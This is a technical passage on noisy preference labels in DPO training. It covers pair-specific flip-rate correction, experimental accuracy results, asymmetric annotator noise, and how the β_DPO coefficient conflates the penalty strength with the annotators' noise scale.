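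−log[(1 − e_x)·p + e_x·(1 − p)].

Training alternates between the flip-rate model and the language model. When e_x is below one half, the loss reduces the recorded label's influence. At one half it ignores the label, and above one half it treats the opposite label as correct.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues corrupted two public datasets using a randomly chosen rule based on features of this kind, which reversed a label whenever its calculated flip probability passed 0.8. They then trained Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, and measured its accuracy on untouched test pairs. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, the results were:

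| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Constant-rate correction | Pair-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The constant-rate correction had fully compensated for 40% random flips in the film-review test, but it did worse than guessing in this simulation, where a pair's features determine whether its label flips. The true flip rate is therefore 100% for some pairs and zero for the rest. For a pair with a 90% preference, a correction with e = 0.4 estimates a clean win rate of 250% if the label survives and −150% if it flips. The correction therefore pushes some gaps towards infinity in the right direction and others in the wrong one.

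These results show that an average flip rate below one half is not enough, since the rate can still exceed one half on many pairs. They are weaker evidence that the pair-specific method would work on human errors. The researchers made the task harder by letting the method see only the features based on length, but a fixed rule is still much easier to learn than carelessness or confusion. The first row, with no added flips, is the closest test to real conditions. The method improved accuracy there but not the win rate against the starting model, which was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

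Replacing p with 1 − p and e with 1 − e leaves the recorded win rate unchanged, so a 90% preference with 30% flips produces the same win rate as a 10% preference with 70% flips. If flip rates above one half are allowed, the rewards could be backwards without any sign of it in the data. The method must therefore rely on a sensible starting model and on the assumption that flips depend on a few simple features. Its convergence proof for the flip-rate model also assumes that the language model already predicts clean preferences correctly. In one set of tests with 20% flips, an initial warm-up phase raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

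Flip rates may also depend on which response the annotator prefers. Suppose annotators always record a preference for the first response correctly, but record 30% of their preferences for the second as preferences for the first. If 40% of them prefer A and A always comes first, it wins 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% of the recorded choices, even though both flip rates are below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that this noise can be reduced to symmetric noise because the order of the responses is arbitrary. In the example, showing A first half the time gives the same result as a constant flip rate of 15%, and A's share drops to 43%, correctly below one half. The reduction does not help if the errors favour something in the responses themselves, such as length.

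*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) models label noise with two flip rates that can vary from pair to pair. Because the rates and the clean preferences are usually unknown, its method learns how much weight to give each label and its reverse, guided by the mathematical form of the best weights. This noise model describes more kinds of error than a constant flip rate does, but it has more unknowns to estimate from the same single label per pair.

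Other recent methods avoid estimating flip rates. *PORT* (2026) describes some that discard suspect pairs and others that limit the influence of outliers. It argues that discarding a pair wastes good text when only some of its words are at fault. Whether a developer needs these methods depends on the data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) finds that standard training can tolerate noisy labels well when preferred and rejected responses are clearly separated in the model's internal features, but is fragile when they overlap.

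### Two scales in one coefficient

In DPO, shrunken reward gaps also reduce how far the language model moves from its starting point. Developers usually treat the method's coefficient, β_DPO, as a control on this movement, but Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β_DPO also contains the annotators' noise scale.

Let λ again be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of A relative to that of B. For the best policy under this penalty, the reward gap between A and B equals λΔ. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

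P(A beats B) = σ(λΔ/s) = σ(β_DPO·Δ), with β_DPO = λ/s.

Setting β_DPO to 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 and a noise scale of 1, or a penalty of 0.5 and a noise scale of 5. Both give the same loss and the same trained model. A developer cannot use preference labels to distinguish the penalty from the noise scale without first fixing a unit for the rewards.

If annotators become twice as noisy while β_DPO stays the same, the language model moves half as far on every pair, as if the developer had doubled the penalty. Random flips have a similar effect. At β_DPO = 0.1, the target Δ for a 90% preference is 22, but flipping 30% of the labels lowers it to 6.6. Experiments that corrupt labels and train by DPO with a fixed coefficient therefore change both the quality of the signal and the distance the model moves. A corrected loss may do better partly because it restores that distance.

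The coefficient also multiplies the size of each training update. Kruzhilov trained a language model with 4 billion parameters at several values of β_DPO, keeping the learning rate fixed. The model moved furthest at an intermediate value, even though a lower value weakens the penalty and should let it move further. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, was 0.54 per token at β_DPO = 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002. At 0.0005 the updates were so small that the model hardly moved. This pattern was clearest with a simple optimiser, and the adaptive optimisers that most developers use partly hide it.

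A developer cannot reliably tell from the loss how far a model has moved from its starting point, because the loss depends only on the product β_DPO·Δ. In one comparison, Kruzhilov doubled β_DPO and halved the learning rate. The two runs had almost identical validation losses, but one moved about three times as far from the starting model as the other, and their win rates on a public benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

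Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β_DPO and subtracting a constant. The best policy stays the same, but β_DPO no longer changes the size of the first updates, and losses from different runs become easier to compare. In tests with matched learning rates, the new loss gave much the same results as the old one, as expected from the algebra. The change separates β_DPO from the learning rate, but the annotators' noise scale and the strength of the penalty remain combined in λ/s.
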